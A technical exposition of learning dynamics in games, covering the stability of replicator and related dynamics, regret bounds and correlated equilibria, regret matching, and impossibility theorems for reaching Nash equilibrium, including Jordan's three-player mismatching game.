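With small steps, a noisy learning rule stays close to the differential equation for its mean dynamics for a long time, so that equation largely determines what the players do. When the payoffs come from a game between the players, their rules form a closed loop. Researchers usually analyze its stability by finding the rest points, where no player's state changes, and checking whether small deviations from them grow or shrink.

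### Linearising the closed loop

The rest points are the states where all the velocities are zero. For two replicator players in matching pennies, the velocities $p(1-p)(4q-2)$ and $q(1-q)(2-4p)$ are both zero only at the four corners and at $p = q = 1/2$.

Near a rest point, we write each strategy in the reduced coordinates as $x_i = x_i^* + N_i w_i$ and keep only the terms proportional to $w$. This gives a linear equation $\dot{w} = Aw$, whose solutions are combinations of terms that evolve as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$. All small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. The imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. When the largest real part is exactly zero, stability depends on the terms left out of the linear equation.

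In matching pennies, dropping the squared terms from the reduced equations leaves

$$\dot{w}_1 = w_2, \qquad \dot{w}_2 = -w_1.$$

The eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2 + 1 = 0$, so they are $\pm i$. To first order, the players circle the equilibrium once every $2\pi \approx 6.3$ units of time and get neither closer nor further away. The table gives the same calculation for other rules, with both players using the same rule.

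| Rule | Eigenvalues at $p = q = 1/2$ | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | $\pm i$ | Closed orbits |
| Projected gradient play | $\pm 2i$ | Closed orbits |
| Smooth fictitious play, $T = 0.5$ | $-1 \pm 2i$ | Spirals in |
| Discounted scores, $T = 0.5$ | $-1 \pm 2i$ | Spirals in |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics | $\pm i$ | Spirals in slowly |

The $-1$ in the third and fourth rows comes from the forgetting term in those rules, $-x$ or $-s$, which pulls the player back. The eigenvalues in the first two rows sum to zero, and the next section shows why they must.

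As the last row shows, eigenvalues of $\pm i$ do not rule out convergence. Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics converge even though they have the same linear part as replicator dynamics. This follows from a quantity Zhang and Stella use, half the sum of the squares of $[p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T}p]_+$, the amounts by which actions beat the player's average payoff. In zero-sum games this quantity falls whenever some player could still gain by deviating. Near the equilibrium the inward pull is of second order, so the distance from equilibrium shrinks like $1/t$ rather than exponentially.

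### Strict equilibria attract

The eigenvalues are even easier to calculate at a corner, where every player uses a pure strategy. Under replicator dynamics, the probability of a rarely played action $\kappa$ grows at the rate $P_\kappa - P_*$, where $P_*$ is the payoff of the action the player is using. Each eigenvalue is therefore the payoff a player would gain by switching to another action while the other players keep theirs.

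At a strict equilibrium, every such gain is negative. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1, so both eigenvalues are $-1$ and a small probability of cooperating shrinks to 37% of its value in each unit of time. At mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection gains 2, so both eigenvalues are $+2$. At each corner of matching pennies, the eigenvalue is $+2$ for the loser and $-2$ for the winner.

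A mixed equilibrium can also repel nearby paths. Suppose both players in matching pennies want the coins to match, so that each gets 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The sign in the second equation changes, giving $\dot{w}_2 = w_1$, and the eigenvalues at $p = q = 1/2$ become $1$ and $-1$. Almost every path that starts nearby moves away and converges to one of the two strict equilibria, where the coins always match.

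### Why the replicator orbits close

The orbits in matching pennies close because replicator dynamics keep the product $c = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ constant. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{\dot{c}}{c} = (1-2p)(4q-2) + (1-2q)(2-4p) = 0.$$

Each value of $c$ between zero and $1/16$ corresponds to a closed curve around the equilibrium, where $c = 1/16$. A path that starts at $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.7$ has $c = 0.0525$, so each player's probability of heads swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

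The product is a special case of a quantity that exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a completely mixed equilibrium $x^*$. Define

$$D = \sum_i \sum_\kappa x^*_{i\kappa} \ln \frac{x^*_{i\kappa}}{x_{i\kappa}},$$

which is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the strategies are from equilibrium. In matching pennies $D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(16c)$. The replicator equation gives the growth rate of each probability, so

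$$\dot{D} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^{\mathsf T} P_i.$$

The terms $x_i^{\mathsf T} P_i$ are the players' payoffs, which sum to zero. The terms $x_i^{*\mathsf T} P_i$ are what each player would earn by using its equilibrium strategy against the other's current one. The equilibrium strategy makes the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so these payoffs don't depend on what the opponent does, and they also sum to zero. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats the corresponding quantity as the energy of a physical system. The players' total distance from equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum.

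With three or more actions, a single constant of motion no longer confines the path to a curve. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a weaker property called Poincaré recurrence, in which almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Their proof follows the differences between a player's accumulated scores. These differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a set of starting points can change shape but not volume as it moves. The constant of motion keeps the differences bounded, and Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded flow that preserves volume must be recurrent.

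The result holds for all follow-the-regularised-leader dynamics, including replicator dynamics, even if the two players use different regularisers. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. They are guaranteed to converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

### Finite steps turn circles into spirals

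Exponential weights, the discrete version of replicator dynamics, does not preserve the orbits. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two players' log-odds of heads. With step size $h$, each player adds $h$ times its payoff difference:

$$a^+ = a + h(4q - 2), \qquad b^+ = b + h(2 - 4p).$$

Near the equilibrium $p \approx \tfrac12 + a/4$ and $q \approx \tfrac12 + b/4$, so $a^+ \approx a + hb$ and $b^+ \approx b - ha$. Squaring and adding gives

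$$(a^+)^2 + (b^+)^2 \approx (1 + h^2)(a^2 + b^2).$$

Each round multiplies a small deviation by $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$, so play spirals outward at any step size $h > 0$, but more slowly when $h$ is smaller. At $h = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.005 per round. Over 500 rounds, or 50 units of time, it compounds to $1.01^{250} \approx 12$, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.12. At $h = 0.01$ the same 50 units take 5,000 rounds, and the deviation only reaches about 0.013.

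Nor does the growth stop once the deviation is large. Under exponential weights, $D$ changes in one round by

$$\sum_i \Big[ \ln \sum_\kappa x_{i\kappa} e^{h P_{i\kappa}} - h\, x_i^{*\mathsf T} P_i \Big].$$

The exponential function is convex, so the logarithm is at least $h\,x_i^{\mathsf T} P_i$, with equality only if the player's payoffs are all equal. The remaining terms cancel as before, so $D$ rises in every round except at an equilibrium. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), earlier work used a potential argument to show that exponential weights goes to the boundary in zero-sum games and then fluctuates erratically near it, even if the only equilibrium is completely mixed.

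Randomness has a similar effect. If each player in matching pennies responds to the action the other drew, every round moves each player's log-odds up or down by $2h$, like a gambler's winnings. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers every nontrivial game with a completely mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are rational. It shows that once the strategies leave any closed region inside the simplex, the expected time until they return is infinite. They may still return, just as a gambler tossing a fair coin is certain to break even again even though the average wait is infinite.

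### Regularised rules and mixed equilibria

The volume argument also applies beyond zero-sum games. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) shows that follow-the-regularised-leader dynamics preserve volume in score space in every finite game. If a completely mixed equilibrium attracted all nearby paths, a small cloud of score differences around it would have to shrink to a point, which is impossible if its volume stays constant. The argument does not rule out convergence to a strict equilibrium, because the score differences then go to infinity and the cloud can keep its volume.

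If an equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the first argument still applies to the smaller game that contains only the actions in use, because with softmax a path that starts on a face of the simplex stays there. So only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, meaning that paths starting nearby stay nearby and converge to the equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every best response is in use at equilibrium, which is true in almost all games.

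The theorem covers only one family of rules, although the paper's title suggests that mixed equilibria and low regret are incompatible in general. Zhang and Stella report that Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics also have vanishing average regret, and these dynamics converge to mixed equilibria in zero-sum games. Abdelraouf and colleagues report that some versions of the regularised rules with added memory also converge to mixed equilibria in these games and keep their regret bounded. Smooth fictitious play and discounted scores fall outside the family because they give past payoffs less weight over time, although the point they settle on is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

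Giannou and colleagues extend the result to noisy, discrete learning, both for players who see what each action would have earned and for players who see only their realised payoffs. In both cases, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with high probability if and only if it is strict. When players see only realised payoffs, suitable schedules include step sizes proportional to $n^{-0.7}$ and an exploration probability proportional to $n^{-0.35}$.

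The instability half of this equivalence is less informative than the stability half. Proving that strict equilibria attract is hard because it requires bounding the total noise over an infinite run. The instability of mixed equilibria follows from a single round, since two actions in use will sometimes yield different payoffs, and the resulting step takes the player out of any sufficiently small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The same argument applies to many rules that respond to noisy payoffs, including some that eventually converge, so we can infer little from it about where play goes later.

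Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, study regularised learning rules in continuous time with noise that never fades. They show that in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. The process can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never converges in matching pennies, which has none. Permanent noise resembles learning with a constant step size, so these results do not cover steps that shrink to zero.

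### Chaos in a game with fifty actions

Some learning dynamics neither settle nor cycle. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) documents this for two players with 50 actions each and payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. Each player uses a form of experience-weighted attraction learning, a model that behavioural economists fit to people's choices. The rule keeps a score for every action, multiplies the old scores by $1 - \alpha$ each round, adds the new payoffs, and plays the softmax of $\beta$ times the scores. This is a discrete version of discounted scores.

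The simulations hold $\beta$ at 0.01 and vary the other parameters. In one case the strategies settle into a cycle, and in others they approach chaotic attractors, on which play never repeats and small differences in the starting point grow until prediction fails. The strategies have $2 \times 49 = 98$ free coordinates, and the attractors range from low-dimensional to high-dimensional. In the highest-dimensional case, an action occasionally becomes highly probable, but for long periods in between its probability falls as low as $10^{-72}$. A player that learned from realised payoffs would almost certainly never sample the action when its probability was that low.

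Long memory makes this behaviour more likely. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the same kind of experiment to more players, and finds complex dynamics more often as the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ rises and as the number of players grows. These dynamics are cycles and chaos when the players' interests tend to conflict, but involve many rest points when their interests tend to agree. Both studies use random games and one family of rules, so they do not show how common chaos is in games that people actually play.

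Learning in small games can also be chaotic, depending on details such as the payoffs and the number of populations. Yuzuru Sato and colleagues found chaos under replicator dynamics in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs for ties. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, note that the ordinary game is not chaotic with one or two replicator populations, but find chaos when three populations play it in a ring. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove a form of chaos for exponential weights in matching pennies. In the space of accumulated scores, one round multiplies the area of a small patch of starting points by $1 + 16h^2c$, which is a 1% expansion at the centre when $h = 0.1$.

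### A regret bound that survives cycling

The players can still have low regret. A replicator player's total regret for not always playing $\kappa$ is at most $\ln(1/x_\kappa(0))$, even if its opponents never settle. If the player starts with equal probability on each of $k$ actions, $x_\kappa(0) = 1/k$, so total regret never exceeds $\ln k$, which is about 0.69 for two actions and 3.9 for fifty. Average regret up to time $t$ is therefore at most $(\ln k)/t$.

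Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that a player who starts with zero scores and uses a regulariser $g$ has regret of at most $\max g - \min g$. For softmax the regulariser is $\sum_\kappa x_\kappa \ln x_\kappa$, which is 0 at a pure strategy and $-\ln k$ at the uniform one, so the bound is again $\ln k$. For the squared penalty $\tfrac12 \sum_\kappa x_\kappa^2$ the bound is $\tfrac12(1 - 1/k)$.

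Discrete steps cost something. If payoffs lie in an interval of width $R$, the regret of exponential weights after $n$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln k}{h} + \frac{h\,n R^2}{8}.$$

In matching pennies with $h = 0.1$, this allows a total regret of up to 6.9 plus 0.05 per round, or about 32 after 500 rounds. A constant step therefore guarantees only a small average regret. The step must shrink for the average to approach zero, and the total regret then grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$.

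Whether unstable play hurts the players depends on their regret. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts two kinds of chaos. In Sato's zero-sum game, the replicator players' strategies change unpredictably, but their regret bound ensures that each player still earns the value of the game on average. In the population games that the paper studies, agents learn with fixed step sizes and share common resources. Their regret can be large, and on average they earn less than they would at equilibrium.

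### From low regret to equilibrium on average

Regret says something about a game only once every player has little of it. Suppose an observer records how often each combination of actions occurs, or is expected to occur, up to time $t$. Call this joint distribution $\pi$. Player $i$'s average payoff is its expected payoff under $\pi$, and what it would have earned by always playing $\kappa$ is the expected payoff of $\kappa$ against the others' part of $\pi$. The difference between the two is average regret. If it vanishes for every player, then in the limit

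$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_i(\kappa, a_{-i})\big] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } \kappa.$$

A distribution with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The argument shows that $\pi$ approaches the set of these equilibria, though it may keep moving within the set. Actions may be correlated under $\pi$ even if the players randomise independently in each round, because their strategies change together over time. A coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium.

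The condition is weak in general. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each may also pick up a coin worth 0.1. Half the time both drive on the left, half the time both drive on the right, and neither ever takes the coin. Each earns 1. The best fixed action, such as "left, with the coin", would have earned $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, so neither driver has any regret. Yet both always use strictly dominated actions, since taking the coin while driving on the same side would earn 0.1 more whatever the other driver does. Flokas and colleagues cite a proof by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that coarse correlated equilibria can put all their probability on such actions.

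Replicator players would eventually stop ignoring the coin. The logarithm of the ratio of "left, without" to "left, with" falls at rate 0.1, so the dominated action dies out. The regret bound alone does not imply this.

In two-player zero-sum games the condition is much stronger. Let $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ be the players' average strategies, $\bar{u}$ the first player's average payoff, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ bounds on their total regret. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the payoff of a fixed action against the opponent's past play is its payoff against the opponent's average. The two regret bounds become

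$$\max_y R_1(y, \bar{x}_2) \le \bar{u} + \frac{\rho_1}{t}, \qquad -\min_y R_1(\bar{x}_1, y) \le -\bar{u} + \frac{\rho_2}{t}.$$

Adding them cancels $\bar{u}$:

$$\max_y R_1(y, \bar{x}_2) - \min_y R_1(\bar{x}_1, y) \le \frac{\rho_1 + \rho_2}{t}.$$

The left side is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from $(\bar{x}_1, \bar{x}_2)$. As it goes to zero, the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. For replicator players who start at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, the regret bounds are $\ln 2$ and $\ln(1/0.3)$, so after 100 units of time the combined gain is at most 0.019. In other games the average payoffs do not cancel, and the average strategies need not approach an equilibrium.

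### Regret matching

A finer notion of regret, called internal regret, gives a better equilibrium. It measures what a player would have gained by playing action $k$ in every round where it played action $j$, rather than by playing one fixed action throughout. The drivers have internal regret because replacing "left, without the coin" with "left, with the coin" would have gained 0.1 each time.

If no player has positive internal regret under a joint distribution, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2012) gives an example in which players look at the weather. If 60% of days are sunny and 40% cloudy, they can play one Nash equilibrium on sunny days and another on cloudy days, and no player gains by deviating from that day's equilibrium. When each player has only two actions, correlated and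 coarse correlated equilibria coincide.

Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, from 2000, drives internal regret to zero with very little computation. After playing $j$, a player calculates, for every other action $k$, how much more it would have earned by playing $k$ in all the rounds when it played $j$, and divides this by the total number of rounds. It switches to $k$ with probability equal to this average divided by a constant $\mu$, or zero if the average is negative, and otherwise repeats $j$. Talebi requires $\mu$ to exceed $2M(m-1)$, where $M$ bounds the size of the payoffs and $m$ is the number of actions.

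For example, suppose the row player in matching pennies has shown heads in six of ten rounds, including the last, and won two of those six. The player earned −2 in total from those six rounds and would have earned 2 by showing tails instead. The difference of 4, averaged over all ten rounds, is 0.4. With $\mu = 4$, the player switches to tails with probability $0.4/\mu = 0.1$ and shows heads again with probability 0.9.

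If all players follow this procedure, the joint distribution of past play converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. The shared history of play replaces an outside signal such as the weather. Hart and Mas-Colell also show that the switching probability need not be proportional to regret; it can be any sufficiently smooth function that is zero at zero regret and positive above it. A simpler variant ignores the last action and plays each action in proportion to its ordinary regret, but it converges only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

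Regret matching needs to know what each action would have earned in every past round. In 2001 Hart and Mas-Colell gave a version for players who see only their realised payoffs. It estimates the missing payoffs from rounds in which the player did choose $k$. After $n$ rounds, the estimated regret for $k$ after playing $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{n} \left[ \sum_{\tau:\, a_\tau = k} \frac{x_\tau(j)}{x_\tau(k)}\, r_\tau \;-\; \sum_{\tau:\, a_\tau = j} r_\tau \right],$$

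where $a_\tau$, $r_\tau$ and $x_\tau$ are the player's action, payoff and mixed strategy in round $\tau$. The ratio corrects for how often the player chooses each action. The player takes $k$ with probability $x_\tau(k)$, so the expected contribution of a round to the first sum is $x_\tau(j) P_k$, exactly what $k$ would have earned in the rounds devoted to $j$. As with other importance-weighted estimates, a small $x_\tau(k)$ makes the result noisy. The player therefore also experiments with a small probability, and the guarantee weakens to approximate correlated equilibrium.

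### What the average hides

Over a full replicator orbit in matching pennies, the players' time-averaged strategies equal the equilibrium. The row player's log-odds of heads change at the rate $4q - 2$, where $q$ is the column player's probability of heads. The log-odds return to their starting value after a full orbit, so $4q - 2$ averages zero and $q$ averages exactly one half. This holds whether $q$ swings between 0.01 and 0.99 or stays between 0.49 and 0.51.

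A column player who stops learning at $q = 0.99$ and keeps playing that strategy can lose 0.98 per round to an opponent who notices, while its average strategy would have been safe. Someone who trains a strategy for a zero-sum game and then stops updating it should therefore save the average. For players who remain in the game, the average describes only their past play.

Regret matching has the same limitation. When Talebi simulated it in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes settled, as the theorem requires, but averages over the latest 200 rounds remained unstable. Players using the rule often repeat one action for long stretches because their chance of switching is small. Giannou and colleagues similarly point out that players using no-regret rules in general could spend arbitrarily long periods on dominated actions while their average payoffs look close to those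 of an equilibrium.

Average strategies can also hide how the players coordinate, so detecting coordination requires recording the joint distribution of their actions. In the driving example, each driver uses the left half the time. If they chose independently, they would choose the same side only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, but they always choose the same side and earn 1.

Averages adapt slowly when the game changes. Suppose the column player plays heads with its equilibrium probability of one half for 1,000 rounds, and the equilibrium probability then falls to one third because the row player's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3. Even if the column player switches to the new equilibrium at once, its average probability of heads over all 2,000 rounds is still $5/12 \approx 0.42$. Zhang and Stella give this slow adaptation as a reason to prefer rules whose current strategies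 converge.

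## Why rules whose only state is the strategy miss Nash equilibrium in some games

In matching pennies, the eigenvalues of replicator dynamics and projected gradient play sum to zero, so neither rule pulls nearby play towards the equilibrium in every direction. A better formula would not solve the problem, because Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a very broad class of rules fails to reach Nash equilibrium in some games. These rules fail because a player that doesn't know the others' payoffs cannot tell where its own equilibrium strategy lies.

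### The 2003 theorem

Take a family of games that share the same players and actions, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium. This is the easiest case for learning, since the players never have to choose between equilibria. A learning rule for the family tells each player how to move in each game:

$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x;\, r_i),$$

where $x$ is the profile of everyone's current strategies and $r_i$ is player $i$'s payoff function. The theorem concerns four conditions:

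- The only state is $x$. Whenever the strategies are the same, the players move in the same way, whatever happened earlier.
- The rule is uncoupled, so the only payoff function in $F_i$ is player $i$'s own.
- $F_i$ is smooth, meaning that its derivatives with respect to $x$ exist and are continuous.
- In every game of the family, the equilibrium is a rest point and every path converges to it. The Jacobian there, which is the matrix of partial derivatives that governs small deviations, has only eigenvalues with negative real parts.

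The last condition makes the rest point hyperbolic, which means that no eigenvalue has a zero real part. Small deviations then die out exponentially.

No rule meets all four conditions on a family that contains every game close to a certain three-player game. "Close" can mean that no payoff differs by more than 0.001, or by any other positive amount. So every rule fails at least one condition, even if the players know almost exactly which game they are in.

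### Jordan's mismatching game

James Jordan introduced the game in 1993. Three players stand in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each wants only to differ from the next player, its successor. Player 3's successor is player 1.

Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for showing heads when its successor shows tails, 1 for showing tails when its successor shows heads, and 0 for a match. In Jordan's original game every $a_i$ is 1. Write $x_i$ for the probability that player $i$ shows heads. Player $i$'s payoff vector is then

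$$\big( a_i (1 - x_{i+1}),\ x_{i+1} \big).$$

Three players in a circle cannot all differ from their successors, so in any combination of pure strategies someone would gain by switching. Nor can only some of them randomise. If one player used a pure strategy, the player before it would have a single best response, also pure, and the same reasoning would continue round the circle until everyone used a pure strategy. In equilibrium all three players therefore randomise, so all three are indifferent. Setting the two entries of the payoff vector equal gives

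$$x_{i+1}^* = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_i}.$$

Each player's equilibrium strategy depends only on the payoff of the player before it. In the original game everyone shows heads half the time.

### The proof

Suppose a rule meets the four conditions, and let $f_i$ be player $i$'s velocity in the original game. Raising $a_3$ from 1 to 1.2 moves the equilibrium from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to about $(0.545, 0.5, 0.5)$, so player 1 has to show heads more often. Player 1's payoff function hasn't changed, so an uncoupled rule gives player 1 the same velocity in both games when the strategies are the same. Player 1 must stand still at the new equilibrium in the new game, so $f_1$ must also be zero at that point.

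The same argument works for any $y$ near one half, since choosing $a_3 = y/(1-y)$ puts the equilibrium at $(y, 0.5, 0.5)$. Therefore

$$f_1(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12) = 0 \quad \text{for all } y \text{ near } \tfrac12,$$

and so $\partial f_1 / \partial x_1 = 0$ at the equilibrium of the original game. Player 1 does not react to its own displacement. Changing $a_1$ and $a_2$ in turn gives the same result for players 2 and 3, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The sum of the diagonal entries, the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Numbers that sum to zero cannot all have negative real parts, which contradicts the fourth condition.

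Hart and Mas-Colell also show how the instability arises. Changing $a_2$ along with $a_3$ moves player 3's equilibrium strategy as well, still without affecting player 1's payoffs. Player 1 must then ignore small displacements of player 3 too, and can respond only to player 2. The Jacobian has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^3 = cde$. The three cube roots of a nonzero number lie 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part and some small deviations grow. If $cde = 0$, all three eigenvalues are zero, which the hyperbolicity condition excludes.

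For replicator dynamics, $c = d = e = -\tfrac12$, and the eigenvalues are $-0.5$ and about $0.25 \pm 0.43i$. If all three players show heads too often by the same small amount, they return to the equilibrium. Any difference between their probabilities of heads grows, doubling about every 2.8 units of time as play spirals outwards. Projected gradient play has eigenvalues twice as large and spirals out twice as fast.

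### Why the game has three players

The Jacobian has zero trace in Jordan's game, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the same is true at any completely mixed equilibrium, provided the family includes enough neighbouring games. In matching pennies, the Jacobian is a two-by-two matrix with a zero diagonal and off-diagonal entries $c$ and $d$, so its eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{cd}$. Either one eigenvalue is positive or both have zero real part. The second case allows slow convergence, which Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics achieve in matching pennies through terms that the linear equation omits.

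With three players and two actions each, this exception requires all the eigenvalues to be zero. Near the equilibrium of Jordan's game, Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics have the same linear part as replicator dynamics, and they spiral outwards too. The argument does not cover rules with no first-order response, such as one that responds to the cube of the payoff difference. The theorem does not settle whether any such rule converges.

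### What the players may know and want

Earlier impossibility results, beginning with Lloyd Shapley's in 1964, concerned players who move towards higher payoffs, as in fictitious play or replicator dynamics. The 2003 proof does not depend on the direction in which payoffs increase, so it also applies to players who try to lower their payoffs or who follow some smooth formula with no purpose. The failure therefore results from the information players lack rather than from short-sighted self-interest.

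The players in the theorem know enough to calculate their payoff vectors $p_i$, so they could follow any payoff-based rule $f_i(x_i, p_i)$. The theorem therefore covers every such rule that is smooth and standard-order.

For these narrower rules the trace is zero in every game. At a completely mixed equilibrium, all of a player's actions earn the same payoff, and any interior strategy belongs to such an equilibrium in some game. A rule with Nash stationarity must therefore satisfy $f_i(x_i, \alpha \mathbf{1}) = 0$ for every interior $x_i$, so when payoffs are equal, a player's own strategy has no effect on how it adjusts. This is why the eigenvalues of replicator dynamics and projected gradient play must sum to zero in matching pennies. Toonsi and Shamma derive the same result for projected gradient play from the payoff matrices, which contain no term linking a player's payoff vector to its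 own strategy.

A second example by Hart and Mas-Colell shows that the difficulty also arises with pure equilibria. Two players each choose a point in a disc, and each wants to match a function of the other's choice. Near the centre the function doubles the other player's point, and further out it also rotates that point, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. This equilibrium is pure and strict. But if both players start at the same small displacement $z$ from the centre and move towards their best responses, each moves away from the centre with velocity $2z - z = z$. The proof extends this to all uncoupled rules that meet the conditions. The players here have a continuum of actions, so the example doesn't contradict the result that strict equilibria of finite games attract replicator dynamics.

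Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that players are in equilibrium if each knows its own payoff function and the others' strategies, and responds optimally. An uncoupled rule may use exactly that information, but it is not enough for a smooth rule to bring players to equilibrium in every game.

### Four ways round the theorem

The proof changes one player's payoffs and leaves the others' alone. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, because changing one player's payoffs changes the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies among the classes in which uncoupled rules reach the set of Nash equilibria.

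**Approximate equilibrium.** Smooth fictitious play at temperature 0.5 is locally stable in Jordan's original game, where its eigenvalues are $-2$ and about $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. This does not contradict the theorem, because in neighbouring games its rest point is not the Nash equilibrium. With $a_3 = 1.2$, it settles at about $(0.524, 0.476, 0.524)$, while the Nash equilibrium is about $(0.545, 0.5, 0.5)$, and each player could gain about 0.02 by deviating.

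Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the responses sharper, but below $T = 0.25$ the rest point in the original game becomes unstable. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are $-1 \pm i/T$, so the rest point is stable at every temperature. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) generalizes this contrast to players who move a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a smoothed best response in each round. If an equilibrium lies in a region that meets a condition called uniform stability, players using any smoothed best response can reach a nearby approximation of it, provided $\eta$ is small enough. If the equilibrium fails the condition, the dynamics become unstable under some ways of smoothing once the smoothing is slight, whatever $\eta$ is.

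The required $\eta$ can be very small. In matching pennies at $T = 0.1$, the linear calculation gives stability only when $\eta$ is below $2/(1 + 1/T^2) \approx 0.02$. Players who want a closer approximation must therefore learn more slowly.

Players who experiment at random can search for an equilibrium instead of moving steadily towards it, but randomness alone is not always enough. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that uncoupled random rules that react only to the latest actions can miss even a pure equilibrium, whereas remembering two rounds is enough to find one.

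If a rule stores something besides the strategy, its Jacobian has additional rows and columns. A fading memory adds negative entries to the diagonal, so the trace can be negative and the contradiction no longer arises. Anticipatory rules, which add a short-term forecast of payoffs, stabilise the equilibrium of Jordan's game while remaining uncoupled. Toonsi and Shamma conclude that the 2003 result depended on rules being both uncoupled and of standard order.

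### A loop of equilibria

The results above concern players who don't know one another's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that even complete information does not always help players reach Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers any deterministic process in which the next strategy profile depends continuously on the current one, including a process run by a central planner who knows every payoff.

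| | 2003 theorem | 2023 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Information allowed | Own payoff function and everyone's strategies | Everything |
| Type of motion | Smooth, in continuous time | Continuous, in continuous or discrete time |
| Games used in the proof | Jordan's game and its neighbours, each with one equilibrium | One game with a loop of equilibria |
| Convergence ruled out | To the equilibrium, with hyperbolic stability | To the set of equilibria, with some quantity falling along every path outside it |

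The 2023 theorem requires every Nash equilibrium to be a rest point, including those on the boundary of the simplex. It also requires a Lyapunov function, a continuous quantity that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set.

The proof uses a two-player game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
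|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria. Starting from (top, left), the column player can switch to right without loss, since it gets 1 either way against top. The row player can then switch from top to middle, since both give it −1 against right. Similar switches lead through (middle, centre), (bottom, centre) and (bottom, left) back to (top, left). At each step, any mixture of the switching player's old and new strategies also gives an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides in the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles.

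Suppose that some dynamics had the required Lyapunov function. Run for long enough, they would carry every profile into a thin tube around the loop while leaving the points of the loop where they are. The space of strategy profiles has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point within it. Applying the dynamics to every stage of this shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the tube, which is impossible because the loop runs once around the tube. Milionis and colleagues express the contradiction through the Conley index, a tool from topology that records the holes in a neighbourhood of an attracting set.

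This doesn't prove that some path must miss the equilibria. Consider a disc in which every interior point moves straight up, slowing as it nears the edge, and every point on the edge is at rest. All paths converge to the edge. But a point just inside the bottom edge travels across the disc to the top, so the edge is not stable and no Lyapunov function exists. Tiny errors could push the state off the bottom edge and, once it had risen to the top, move it back around the edge to the bottom.

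Milionis and colleagues describe how to build such dynamics for the game above, with the loop as the edge of the disc. The abstract of an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), said that some starting points never end up at an equilibrium. The disc example shows that this overstates the theorem, which rules out stable convergence to the whole set of equilibria but still allows each path to converge.

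### What escapes the topological theorem

The loop exists because the game is degenerate, meaning that exact ties between payoffs give some strategies extra best responses. Almost all games are nondegenerate and have finitely many isolated equilibria. For any such game, Milionis and colleagues construct convergent dynamics that move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by deviating. That total is zero at every equilibrium, so all equilibria are rest points.

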